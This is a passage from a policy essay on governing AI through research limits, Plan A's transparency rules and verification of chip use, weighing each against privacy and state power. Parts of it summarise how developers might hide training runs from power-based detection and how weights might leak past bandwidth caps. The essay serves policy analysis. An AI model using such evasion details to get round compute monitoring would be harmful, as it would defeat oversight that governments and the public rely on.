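The draft combines most of these instruments. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the computing power needed to train it. It also covers training methods that would let developers work outside monitored data centres, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities. The limits would apply to machine learning first, but the coalition could extend them to other approaches, including brain-inspired AI, if those seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

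An international body would sort restricted research into controlled research, which could continue under government monitoring, and prohibited research, which would have to stop. Governments could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research, or help others to do it, and they would have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing it. The body would also interpret the categories and could revise them as technology changes. That flexibility is probably necessary in a fast-moving field, but a researcher could begin a project legally and find it prohibited a year later.

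To check compliance, each country would set up an agency that stays in touch with researchers in fields close to the restricted research and penalises violations. The agency would run a secure channel where anyone who accidentally discovered a much more efficient training method would be expected to report it. The United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted research and people now working in neighbouring fields, and could track their employment. They could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations. An American researcher might therefore have to answer Chinese officials' questions about legal work.

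The draft calls for proportionate penalties, but in their commentary Scher and colleagues say penalties may need to be severe, and cite the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Brian Chau's warning in From the New World about arrests for publishing fairly describes this part of the proposal.

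Researchers would get some protection. Their home government could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct, and officials would have to keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. Researchers could also ask which research is restricted, or ask for the restrictions to be changed. But neither Article VIII nor Article IX, which covers verification, provides an appeal to a court.

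The strongest protections are for whistleblowers. Governments would have to prevent retaliation against them, non-disclosure agreements could not silence them, and they and their families could get asylum abroad. These protections would help someone who discovers a secret project but would not help a researcher under false suspicion, and the financial rewards that Scher and colleagues suggest for informants could lead to more false reports.

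Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous because a handful of people could end up in control of a superintelligence. Readers who share their fears may find this a persuasive defence of the whole treaty. It doesn't show that research controls are mild, and it won't persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely.

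### Why the draft pairs research limits with chip limits

The chip rules in the draft are already strict. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues still think the chip rules would fail without limits on research. If a government limits only computing power, developers can keep improving AI through better algorithms. They then need fewer and fewer chips to build dangerous AI, until inspectors would have to monitor home computers as well. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is feasible and also consider it morally undesirable. They see restricting a fairly small number of researchers as partly a way to avoid monitoring everyone who owns a computer.

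This reasoning is a serious problem for the claim that chip governance spares individuals. If chip limits work only together with research limits, citizens would live under both, and the relevant measure is how much the two together intrude on them.

But whether a government needs a package or can rely on chips alone depends on how much it wants to prevent and for how long. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly decades, and over that time small improvements in algorithms add up. A government that only wants to know who is carrying out the largest training runs this year can ignore most algorithmic research. So can one that wants to slow development for a few years, unless someone makes a sudden breakthrough.

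### How many people do relevant research

No register of AI researchers exists, so any count depends on who counts as one. Scher and colleagues estimate the sizes of several groups, from a small core to everyone with basic technical knowledge. The last column applies the 1% error rate from the earlier example to each group.

| Group | Estimated size | Basis | People wrongly flagged at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
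| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Common belief, plus one research head's estimate of fewer than 150 | A few |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 | Names on six papers and announcements, adjusted upwards | 50 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | Estimated attendance | 700 |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | 1 million | Staff totals of ten companies | 10,000 |
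| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Users of Hugging Face and students of an online course | 100,000 for every 10 million |

The figure of 5,000 is the most useful for a ban on frontier research. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named for GPT-5, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, and got 2,708. They then nearly doubled that number, which was a guess, to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish enough detail to count. Contributor lists can also include people who prepared data or managed infrastructure and never worked on algorithms, while a single list per company omits staff on other projects.

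The larger figures are even rougher. Some people attend several conferences, and many good researchers attend none. The hardware total includes 263,000 Samsung employees, most of whom have nothing to do with AI chips. Scher and colleagues accept that the core technical staff are probably a small part of that million, and say it might be cheaper to monitor the companies.

The paper concludes that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research it proposes to restrict. That seems reasonable for present methods, since 5,000 people work at the leading companies and some academics could do similar work. This is fewer people than most laws cover. But the draft also covers people in adjacent areas, so officials would observe more people than they restrict.

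### Could a ban affect only a few hundred people?

Supporters of research limits can argue that frontier AI progress depends on a small group of specialists. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI research lab, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. If progress depends on even a few hundred specialists, a narrow ban could leave almost every other researcher alone. Most of these specialists work for large companies, so the government could deal with their employers, much as it would under a chip rule.

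Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe an even milder approach. If AI systems came close to automating AI research at a dangerous level, the government would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. The government could influence research this way without licensing individual researchers or reading their papers before publication. Fist and colleagues are not sure, however, that slowing AI down would do more good than harm.

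The reply works best while progress requires expensive experiments. Luan's estimate covered people he would trust with a great deal of compute, and someone outside that group might still find a method that needs much less. Scher and colleagues admit that work on alternative forms of AI might involve only "a few researchers and commonly available hardware". Officials would have to look far beyond the few hundred specialists to find those researchers. If a discovery were published, people everywhere could read it, so a ban on passing it on would restrict many people who had never worked at a frontier company.

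Even if the ban stayed narrow, a few hundred people would be barred from working in their field, perhaps for decades. Compensation could replace their salaries, but not their freedom to pursue or discuss the subject they know best. A law can treat a small group very badly, and the group's size is a reason to protect its members better.

### Compulsory publication in Plan A

Plan A, part of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, takes nearly the opposite approach to secrecy and makes all AI research public. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes the principle as letting everyone see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. Under Plan A, a more efficient training method would appear online almost at once, whereas MIRI's draft would keep it from publication.

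Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, companies would develop new models only in special research data centres. Model weights, some training data and other sensitive material would stay in a sealed database that no person could view directly. Researchers inside could see the code and experiment records, and any member of the public could request them. Each data centre would limit outgoing information to about one megabyte a second and copy all of it to a public archive, to make it hard to smuggle out the weights, which are very large files.

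Company owners would bear much of the burden because they would lose the secret methods that keep them ahead of competitors, which is a commercial loss rather than an intrusion on individuals. Academics and small companies would gain, since anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and study the latest models. Anyone could also read a paper or pass it on without a licence.

The researchers inside would have less privacy, because the public archive would log everything they do on the research computers. Rivals, journalists and foreign governments could follow their work day by day. Many researchers would dislike having every failed experiment on display. According to the transparency plan, companies might also avoid safety research that could embarrass them, because they couldn't hide the results. But the logs would cover only work on those computers, not researchers' private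 lives.

Some users would be affected too. The services that keep no user data would be limited to lower-risk uses of models behind the frontier. Data centres would log work in dangerous areas, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, and send those logs to safety researchers. A biologist using AI to study a virus would therefore have less confidentiality than someone asking for legal advice.

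Even with compulsory publication, the United States and China would still decide under Plan A which algorithms to allow and how quickly companies could improve them. In the discussion of *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, one of the plan's authors concedes that these limits are harder to run through markets than those for which the plan uses tradable permits. Officials would have to make more of the decisions themselves, although the public could examine the same evidence and challenge them. The same author says total transparency is not essential to Plan A, so a government could adopt the plan with more secrecy.

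More secrecy would be harder on researchers. One alternative in the transparency plan keeps research inside a guarded site and releases only approved reports, but lets staff come and go. A stricter one bars researchers from leaving the site or communicating with anyone outside. The plan estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47% from the guarded site and 14% if staff could not leave. These estimates are very rough and were not made by security experts. The large drop between the last two figures makes sense, though, because researchers who go home can remember what they learned, so a government may have to confine the people who know an algorithm to keep it secret.

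## Whether chip use can be checked without exposing users

An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre learns about the owner and its equipment, but doesn't learn what the chips are being used for. The same 20,000 chips could be training a new model, simulating the climate or answering medical questions from millions of people. To tell these uses apart, someone has to examine the computation or the traces it leaves, and the computation contains other people's data.

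Suppose a hospital group rents chips to train a model on its patients' scans. The cloud provider knows the hospital as a customer, but its machines also hold the scans of patients who have never dealt with it. Once the model is finished, doctors will send it questions about new patients. A check on how the chips are used could expose the hospital, its doctors or its patients, depending on how closely an inspector looks.

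Cloud providers currently design their systems so that they typically can't inspect or keep customers' code and data, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how these companies could help regulate AI. They make exceptions for maintenance and legal orders. In 2022, the US government used a foreign intelligence law to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. If a new rule makes providers collect more about their customers' work, officials may later be able to demand that information too.

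Inspectors could check chip use in several ways:

| Method | What goes in | What the inspector learns | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Customer's identity, chips and hours | Who rented how much | Providers already keep them |
| Power and network measurements | Electricity use and data traffic | Whether the chips are probably training a model | Promising in tests and simulations |
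| Location report | A timed reply from the chip | Roughly where the chip is | Nvidia has a version |
| Signed statement from the chip | Fingerprints of code, model and data | Which program ran | Partly on sale, with doubtful security |
| Re-running a sample | The code, model and data for that sample | Whether the claimed results are genuine | Research stage |
| Cryptographic proof | A calculation on hidden data | "Compliant" or "not compliant" | Very slow |

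### Bills and chip-hours

Providers charge by chip type and time used, so they already hold the figures an inspector needs to estimate the maximum size of a job. Customers can hardly falsify these figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this method as ready for use, although one provider's records don't cover a customer's rentals elsewhere or chips that a company owns itself.

Suppose a law makes providers report three facts about every job of 27.8 million chip-hours or more: the customer's identity, the number of chips and the hours. That is how long H100-class chips need for 10^26 operations at full speed, so no smaller job on such chips could have reached that figure. Four invented customers show who would appear, if a service that runs all year counts as one job:

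| Customer | Rental | Chip-hours | In the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company training a model | 40,000 chips for 90 days | 86.4 million | Yes |
| Chatbot company | 20,000 chips for a year | 175.2 million | Yes |
| Hospital group | 500 chips for 30 days | 360,000 | No |
| Graduate student | 8 chips for two days | 384 | No |

An official could infer that the AI company spent about $173 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. If the company was training at 40% of full speed, it performed about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a new model may come out soon after the rental ends. Competitors would like to know this, so the report needs protection as a trade secret. The official could also follow the chatbot company's growth from year to year, but would not learn who its users are or what they ask.

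The threshold would have to be 77 times lower to include the hospital and about 72,000 times lower to include the student. Officials would have some reason to lower it, because a developer could split a job among several providers. Lowering it to a tenth of its current level would catch a job split equally among ten providers. The report would then include customers who used about 1,300 chips for three months, at a cost of roughly $5.6 million. This would add smaller companies to the report, but still no private individuals.

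Providers could instead compare their customer lists to find split jobs, but comparing complete files would be worse for privacy because these can contain identity documents, bank details, login locations and cookies that show which websites customers have visited. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests sharing information in a form that protects privacy, and says that few developers could probably find more than ten providers with enough chips for such a split.

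### Power and network traffic

Chip-hours don't show whether a customer is training a model or running one. Electricity use can help, because chips in a large training run usually repeat the same cycle of calculation and communication in step, and this rhythm is visible in the power supply. Software trained on measurements of power, data traffic and chip activity can recognise such patterns, and in one set of tests it identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial data centre would have. A 5% error rate may also be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer.

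Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method that needs only a power meter on the whole facility, reading at least twice a second. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs against a background of inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They then tried eight ways of hiding a run, and only one worked. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, hiding a run this way required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

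These are the error rates that were missing when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* appeared in April 2026, but they come from simulated data centres and from comparing AI training with inference. A real facility may also run climate or financial models, which are hard to tell from AI training by power use alone.

The hospital would lose very little privacy to a meter like this. The inspector would learn that someone in the building was probably training a model, but nothing about the patients. Measurements closer to the chips can reveal more, and *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that some could expose details of a customer's data.

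Network traffic can reveal far more, depending on whether inspectors record its volume or its content. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes devices that would copy a random sample of the data passing between machines. These network taps work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the inspector has the key. In the hospital's case, the sample could include patients' scans.

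A less intrusive version would store only a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data. A scan is practically impossible to reconstruct from its hash, but anyone who has the scan can check whether the two match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which inspectors hash and time-stamp all traffic in and out of a data centre. If they later question a job, the operator must show that its declared work matches the hashes. Patients' privacy depends on how the operator does this, because handing over the original data would expose it to the inspectors. The method also does not show whether the declared work was allowed.

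### Reports from the chip

A location report gives only the data centre's rough position, estimated from how long a chip takes to reply, so it reveals less about users than a power meter does. Repeating the check every day adds no information unless someone moves the chip. Someone who also had the provider's rental records could work out where a customer's data was being processed, but not where the customer was, since the customer could be on another continent.

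Location can also be checked without a signal from the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could track random samples of chips from the factory to destruction, using site visits, unique identification numbers and perhaps video cameras. They would consider exempting people who own only a few chips. Cameras would record data-centre staff, but cloud customers would lose almost no privacy.

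A much more ambitious kind of report would cover what a chip computed. The chip would start only with approved system software, which would record fingerprints of the code, the model and the data, then sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. An inspector could use the signed record to confirm that a company trained a given model with the code it declared. The inspector would still have to test or see that code to decide whether it was permitted.

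A related feature called Confidential Computing can run those tests privately. The hospital and the inspector would agree on a program, then each would supply encrypted data that only this program could read. The program would test the hospital's model and release only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used this technology in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and with OpenMined, which develops software for private audits. The feature can also hide data from the cloud provider, so patients could have more privacy than they do now.

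That depends on the hardware being secure, and Baker and colleagues doubt that it is. According to an Intel report they cite, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024. A weakness could let a dishonest company forge its statements, or let a thief read the hospital's scans. Manufacturers often can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

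Counting a chip's operations would reveal less than identifying the program it runs. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but its designers meant them to find faults, not to stop determined cheats. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread enough. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on bills and measurements to work out the number of operations.

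### The dispute over on-chip controls

Critics of on-chip controls object to how officials might use them as much as to what the chips would reveal. Vipra argues in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that the problems would remain even if engineers protected everyone's data. Governments could extend the controls beyond their original purpose, as police forces have done with facial recognition brought in to find missing children. Temporary licences would also let a chip company or a government decide how buyers may use their chips.

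Vipra's argument relies on analogies with other technologies and groups together functions with very different effects. A chip that reports only its total number of operations reveals little to an official and cannot stop anyone's work, but one that shuts down without a new licence gives the licensing body power over every computing job, even if that body learns nothing about the data. Baker and colleagues accept that such locks could be dangerous if the wrong people controlled them. They suggest requiring several parties to approve a shutdown, or letting the chips' owner grant the licences while the inspector watches but has no veto.

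In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors, which he said would help hackers and hostile governments. He distinguished these from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's location finder. Nvidia later decided to require location checks at certain foreign cloud providers, which is consistent with its opposition to remote shutdown. But software that a provider must run is not optional, so Reber's distinction does not settle whether compulsory reporting is acceptable.

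Sensors and network taps outside the chip would avoid some of this dispute. Data-centre owners could examine them before installation, and inspectors could add some versions to existing machines. The devices could still contain hidden spying functions, so Baker and colleagues recommend simple, published designs that both sides vet, with physical limits on what the devices can transmit. They would also be less precise, since a power meter can only estimate how much work the chips did. The most thorough network taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips.

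### Repeating the work, or proving it

Another way to check a company's account of its work is to repeat part of it. The company declares which code, model and data it used. An inspector chooses random segments, runs them again on trusted computers and compares the results. Sampling keeps the number of exposed users small. If 1% of the declared segments were false and the check caught every false one it tested, 300 random segments would give a 95% chance of finding at least one:

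1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

A chatbot company could handle a billion conversations and have to rerun only a few hundred for an inspector. But the people in those conversations could suffer a serious loss of privacy, because their actual questions would go into the inspector's computer.

Baker and colleagues propose running the checks in a secured group of computers. The inspector would make sure that the computers worked as claimed, while the company controlled what data left them. Ideally, only a verdict would come out. Limiting the rate of outgoing data would protect a large model better than a person's messages. If 1,000 bits a second could still leak, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take about 250 years to escape, but a private message of 1,000 characters would take eight seconds. The company would therefore also have to control what the outgoing data contained.

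The method is not ready to use against a company determined to cheat. Companies might fake results they never computed, and researchers are still developing tests to catch this. An honest company may also have trouble passing the check, because the same model can give slightly different results when it is run again.

Cryptographic proofs would let the company keep the data. In a zero-knowledge proof, the company shows mathematically that a hidden calculation followed a rule, and the inspector checks the proof without seeing the inputs. The hospital could prove that its training run stayed under a size limit without revealing anything else about the run.

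Computing the proofs is the main difficulty. In an informal test on very small models, proving that a model had produced a given token (a word or part of one) took more than a million times as long as producing it. At that rate, a company that set aside 0.1% of its computing power could prove one token in a billion. Random sampling could make even that small a share useful, but if each proof also had to cover 10,000 earlier tokens in the conversation, the company might prove only one in ten trillion.

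Even a perfect proof reveals the answer to the inspector's question. The hospital can answer whether a run stayed below 10^26 operations without disclosing anything about patients, but answering whether its files contain genetic data discloses something about what it is studying. Answering a long series of narrow questions could disclose much more. Limits on what inspectors may ask therefore matter as much as the cryptography.

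### Can inspectors find only the dangerous uses?

The strongest objection comes from a specialist in AI computing who took a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. After months of searching, the specialist concluded that no known technical method can identify or prevent only the excessively risky uses of AI chips while protecting the privacy and freedom of nearly everyone else. Uranium, which advocates of chip control often use as a comparison, is easier to supervise. In large quantities it has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so a government can supervise power stations and ignore what people do with the electricity. AI chips have countless uses, and the harmful ones run on the same machines as the rest. The specialist still considers some export controls and customer checks justified.

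The objection is weakest against rules about the size of training runs. An inspector checking whether someone has carried out a very large training run does not need to separate good purposes from bad ones. Billing records can rule out most customers, and a power meter can help identify training among the few who remain, both without revealing a patient's scan or a user's question.

Rules about the properties of a model are harder to enforce, but inspectors can enforce them without reading everyone's data. Suppose a law required companies to test powerful models for help with biological weapons before releasing them widely. An inspector could run the tests on the model in a secured computer. To confirm that the company later released the same model, the inspector could check a chip's signed statements or repeat a small sample of answers. These methods need better security and more development,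 but they don't require inspectors to know why people use the model.

The objection is right about rules that concern what a particular user is doing. An attacker and a defender looking for flaws in the same software could rent the same chips, draw the same power and run the same program. A signed statement would correctly identify the program in both cases, and re-running the work would reproduce both results, but neither would show who meant harm. A cryptographic proof could help only if someone had first defined harmful use precisely enough for a computer to test, and Baker and colleagues describe turning policy aims into such technical rules as an unsolved problem.

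*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question whether providers could use the general data they already collect to tell that someone is running a model for a malicious cyberattack. Random sampling does not help much with rare abuses. If one conversation in a million were dangerous, an inspector would have to examine about 3 million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

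A government could instead require AI companies to filter users' requests automatically. Inspectors could then check that the approved filter was running and would not need to read most messages. But the filter would have to process every message, and a person would probably have to read some of those it flagged. Innocent users would lose less privacy than under a general right of inspection, though more than under a rule about size.

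Baker and colleagues avoid much of the problem by limiting their proposals to jobs that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that a powerful model might be dangerous even when someone runs it on a small scale. A government that wanted to catch those uses through chips would have to examine much smaller customers in much more detail.

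## Whether control over chips becomes control over citizens

A law that places duties only on companies can still reduce citizens' freedom in three ways. Companies may hand over what they know about their customers (disclosure). Lawmakers or officials may extend a narrow rule to more people and more purposes (widening). Whoever controls something everyone depends on can put pressure on anyone (leverage).

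A cloud provider that reports its customers' names is an example of disclosure, and a compute threshold that drops until it covers small firms is an example of widening. Leverage doesn't require information about individuals, because a government that could switch off a country's AI chips would have power over that country's businesses.

### Plan A and the "global panopticon"

The argument became heated in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project published Plan A. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that several critics called the plan an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". He replies mainly by comparing it to the regulation of controlled medicines, which has not led to a police state.

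He adds that people already live with the kind of monitoring they fear. Banks check their customers, and AI companies read some conversations. In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it.

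Alexander sees three real drawbacks to Plan A's chip rules: heavier regulation of the chip industry, possibly a temporary tax on consumer hardware, and an end to new open-weight models, which anyone may download. He thinks the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to the 95th. These figures are guesses, and a footnote gives his own estimate (40th to 75th), a chip expert's (20th to 95th) and one from the AI model Claude Fable (60th to 97th). All these estimates are of the burden on companies, and he expects chip prices to rise by only a few per cent.

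This responds well to the fear that officials will inspect laptops, but poorly to the worry about disclosure. Banks run their checks on customers, and those checks aren't harmless just because people tolerate them. The Canadian case doesn't answer the worry about disclosure well either. It shows that companies can read private conversations without any chip law, but after the shooting Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's executives to discuss when they should pass such material to the police.

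*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, objects on privacy grounds that nearly all AI would run in data centres where taps on the cables would give governments physical access to unencrypted traffic. The plan caps consumer services that promise to keep no user data at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. It allows another 100 million under a weaker, probabilistic promise, and up to 100 billion with no such promise. If the world used these allowances in full, about a millionth of its AI computing would carry the full promise.

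That figure exaggerates how many people would lose privacy, since an ordinary chat takes far less computing than a research project or a factory full of robots. But anyone who wanted advice from a frontier model would give up the full guarantee.

The critique also argues that governments could drop the privacy promise and keep the rest of Plan A. The plan gives each country strong reasons to keep its chips under the agreement, but no comparable reason to keep deleting its citizens' data. Daniel Kokotajlo replied for the AI Futures Project that the two governments could switch to a more authoritarian version, but that this counts against rival plans too. He added that Plan A would still work with a much larger share of computing under the no-retention rule. His first point is fair if the only alternative is a rival plan. It is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to install the taps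 at all, because they would still be there under the next government.

### The end of new open-weight models

After 2030, Plan A would stop large companies in the United States and China from training new open-weight models, but nobody would search personal computers for old ones. Alexander considers the ban a real loss of freedom but suggests that it may not matter much. Training the latest open-weight models costs more than $100 million in 2026, and if a model costs $10 billion in 2030, companies may no longer want to give it away. That forecast cannot justify the ban, because the ban would prevent very little if companies stopped releasing models anyway, and would otherwise take away models that people would have had.

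The safety argument for the ban is better. Someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the plan's authors, says that doing so takes far less computing than training a new model from published code. In exchange for the ban, Plan A would require research to be published, which would let any company with enough chips train a comparable model. The plan predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

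This exchange benefits companies more than individuals. A private person cannot afford to follow a published recipe that costs $10 billion, but with suitable hardware they could run a downloaded model without any company recording their questions.

Alexander says the ban has nothing to do with surveillance. He is right about enforcement, because governments would only have to deal with the few companies able to train such models. But the ban would remove the main way to use new, advanced AI outside the monitored data centres, which would make disclosure harder to avoid. Although governments would enforce the ban through the owners of chips, it restricts publishing, so it is closer to the controls on research and code than to a chip register.

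Kokotajlo says Plan A would still work without its ban on open-weight models, so a government could adopt the chip rules and leave those models alone. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government might instead ban open-weight models and never make companies publish their research.

### Why AI chips are not like uranium

Supporters of strict chip control often say that governments already control uranium without oppressing anyone. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* rejects this comparison. A government can supervise uranium without watching the people who use the electricity it generates, but an AI chip is more like the electricity itself, so officials who want to control its uses have to watch the users.

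Governing chips still intrudes less on individuals than governing knowledge and people when the rules only count chips or measure training runs, and better technology may make stricter rules less intrusive. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) predicts that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly through computations that protect privacy.

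However, privacy technology would not reduce the government's leverage. A country without uranium can generate power from gas or wind, but a company that could not get a licence for AI chips would have to rent them from a licensed owner, who would have good reason to stay on the government's side. This matters more as more of the economy runs on AI.

The essay's main concern is that such power would become permanent. Whoever ran a strict regime over the world's computing power could use that control to stay in office, which the essay argues is especially dangerous while democracies are weakening. It argues that this risk is probably greater than the dangers the controls would prevent, but it estimates neither. This is a serious argument against a regime as strict as Plan A, but it gives little reason to oppose a requirement to report very large training runs.

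Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, makes a similar charge against Plan A. He says its checks would detect a country that broke the agreement but would not stop a government from abusing its new powers. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the US government already has such powers. It can look inside data centres, take over a company's production under the Defense Production Act, and block a model's release through export controls.

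A commenter pointed out that a government that uses these powers loses political support and might lose in court. This seems right, and it matters for leverage because officials who must fight for access each time will use it less than officials whose equipment is already installed. One Plan A author later acknowledged that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and called this a downside for anyone who expects them to use the power badly.

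Alexander's better defence is that leaving AI alone could concentrate power even more. He expects one company to win the race for advanced AI and then either merge with its government or come under that government's control, leaving ordinary people little to decide. Plan A aims for 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries, all with about equally good AI. But *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that AI could further concentrate power in China's party-state. Rival powers may keep one another in check without protecting their own citizens.

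Some of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. The writer Ramez Naam says that Plan A violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches, though he grants that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarian rule. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds the charge hyperbolic and says that Naam compares the plan with a world in which unrestricted AI happens to go well.

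For Mowshowitz, the crux is whether superintelligence is coming. That may well determine how much intrusion a person will accept, but it doesn't change how much intrusion there would be, since a network tap reveals the same things either way.

### What happened with bank reporting

In From the New World, Brian Chau warns that chip registers could lead to wider state control. He says that states rarely collect meticulous records of something and then leave it alone, and that a state which wants to know everything about an area will "inevitably demand omnipotence over it". He gives no examples. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 is a useful test of his claim because, like a chip register, it places duties on companies, and official figures cover decades of its use.

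Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, banks, casinos and money-transfer businesses must report anyone who pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The report includes the person's name, address and taxpayer number. Banks must also report suspicious transactions, generally those of $5,000 or more. Disclosure was therefore part of the law's design, but how far the law has widened is an open question.

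The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for cash reports in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. The number of reports rose by about 62% from fiscal year 2002 to 2023. An adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

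Recent totals come from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), published by the Treasury bureau that collects the reports:

| Fiscal year | Cash reports | Suspicious activity reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20.6 million | 4.3 million |
| 2023 | 20.9 million | 4.6 million |
| 2024 | 20.5 million | 4.7 million |
| 2025 | 21.5 million | 4.8 million |

GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) concluded that businesses could file far fewer cash reports without harming law enforcement. Businesses had filed nearly 50 million by April 1993, and at the current rate they file that many in less than two and a half years.

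Inflation is only part of the explanation. According to GAO, Congress and the Treasury also required more kinds of business to file, and to supply more information. In 1987 the Treasury told financial institutions to add up a person's cash transactions each day, so that nobody could avoid a report by splitting a large sum. A chip regulator would have a similar reason to collect more data if customers began to split large jobs among cloud providers.

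The cost of reaching a compute threshold could fall much faster than the real value of the cash threshold did. Inflation took 51 years to reduce the real value of $10,000 to about a seventh. If computing gets 30% cheaper each year, the cost of a fixed number of operations would fall that far in less than six years.

Investigators open few of the cash reports. Businesses filed about 167 million from fiscal year 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal in those years. Total use is higher because some agencies also download the data into their own systems. Even with those systems included, agencies accessed less than 3% of the decade's reports in 2023, the latest full year that GAO examined.

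A report that no one has opened can still appear in a search. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal year 2025, and 464 agencies had access to its search tool. Most of the people in the records have done nothing wrong, but officials can look them up without first showing a bank any reason for suspicion.

The reports do help investigators, though they seem to help mostly once a case is under way. IRS criminal investigators searched them in 94% of their cases in fiscal year 2025 (IRS, 2026). FinCEN says that 11.7% of these investigators' new cases began with a report of some kind, and 9.2% of those began with a cash report, so cash reports started only about 1.1% of new cases.

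Law enforcement agencies have opposed higher reporting thresholds because they would lose information. Doubling both thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018, according to an analysis that GAO cites.

*Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (2026), testimony from the libertarian Cato Institute, says that only 0.013% of suspicious activity reports concern terrorism. The most common reasons for filing one are that a bank was unsure where a customer got the money, or that a transaction was below the $10,000 cash threshold. A rule about large sums has made some smaller ones look suspicious. Chip rules could similarly make customers look suspicious if their rentals stay just below a compute threshold.

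The bank figures support Chau's claim about widening, but not his word "inevitably" or the idea that records must lead to total control. Americans can still deposit and withdraw cash, and the growth has mainly been in the amount of reporting. FinCEN can also cut foreign companies off from the American financial system, as it did to the Huione Group of Cambodia in October 2025. That power targets companies suspected of money laundering, but it is some evidence that control of a shared system can give leverage over those who use it.

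The bank comparison probably overstates the danger to individuals under today's chip rules, because ordinary people use banks every day but few rent large numbers of AI chips. A chip register could grow much larger and still list mostly companies.

### Safeguards

Different safeguards work against different routes:

| Safeguard | Route it mainly blocks | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope in the statute | Widening | Lawmakers change them, or a fixed threshold drifts |
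| Customer records stay with companies | Disclosure | Officials make very broad requests |
| Judicial review | Disclosure and leverage | Courts act too late or lack independence |
| Expiry dates | Widening | Renewal becomes routine |
| Split control | Leverage | Each party can act alone |

The Bank Secrecy Act required reports to be highly useful but left the dollar threshold to the Treasury. A chip law could be more precise by stating a minimum size, excluding consumer hardware, forbidding the use of customer records for other purposes, and adjusting the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Officials would then need the legislature's approval to extend the rule to smaller customers.

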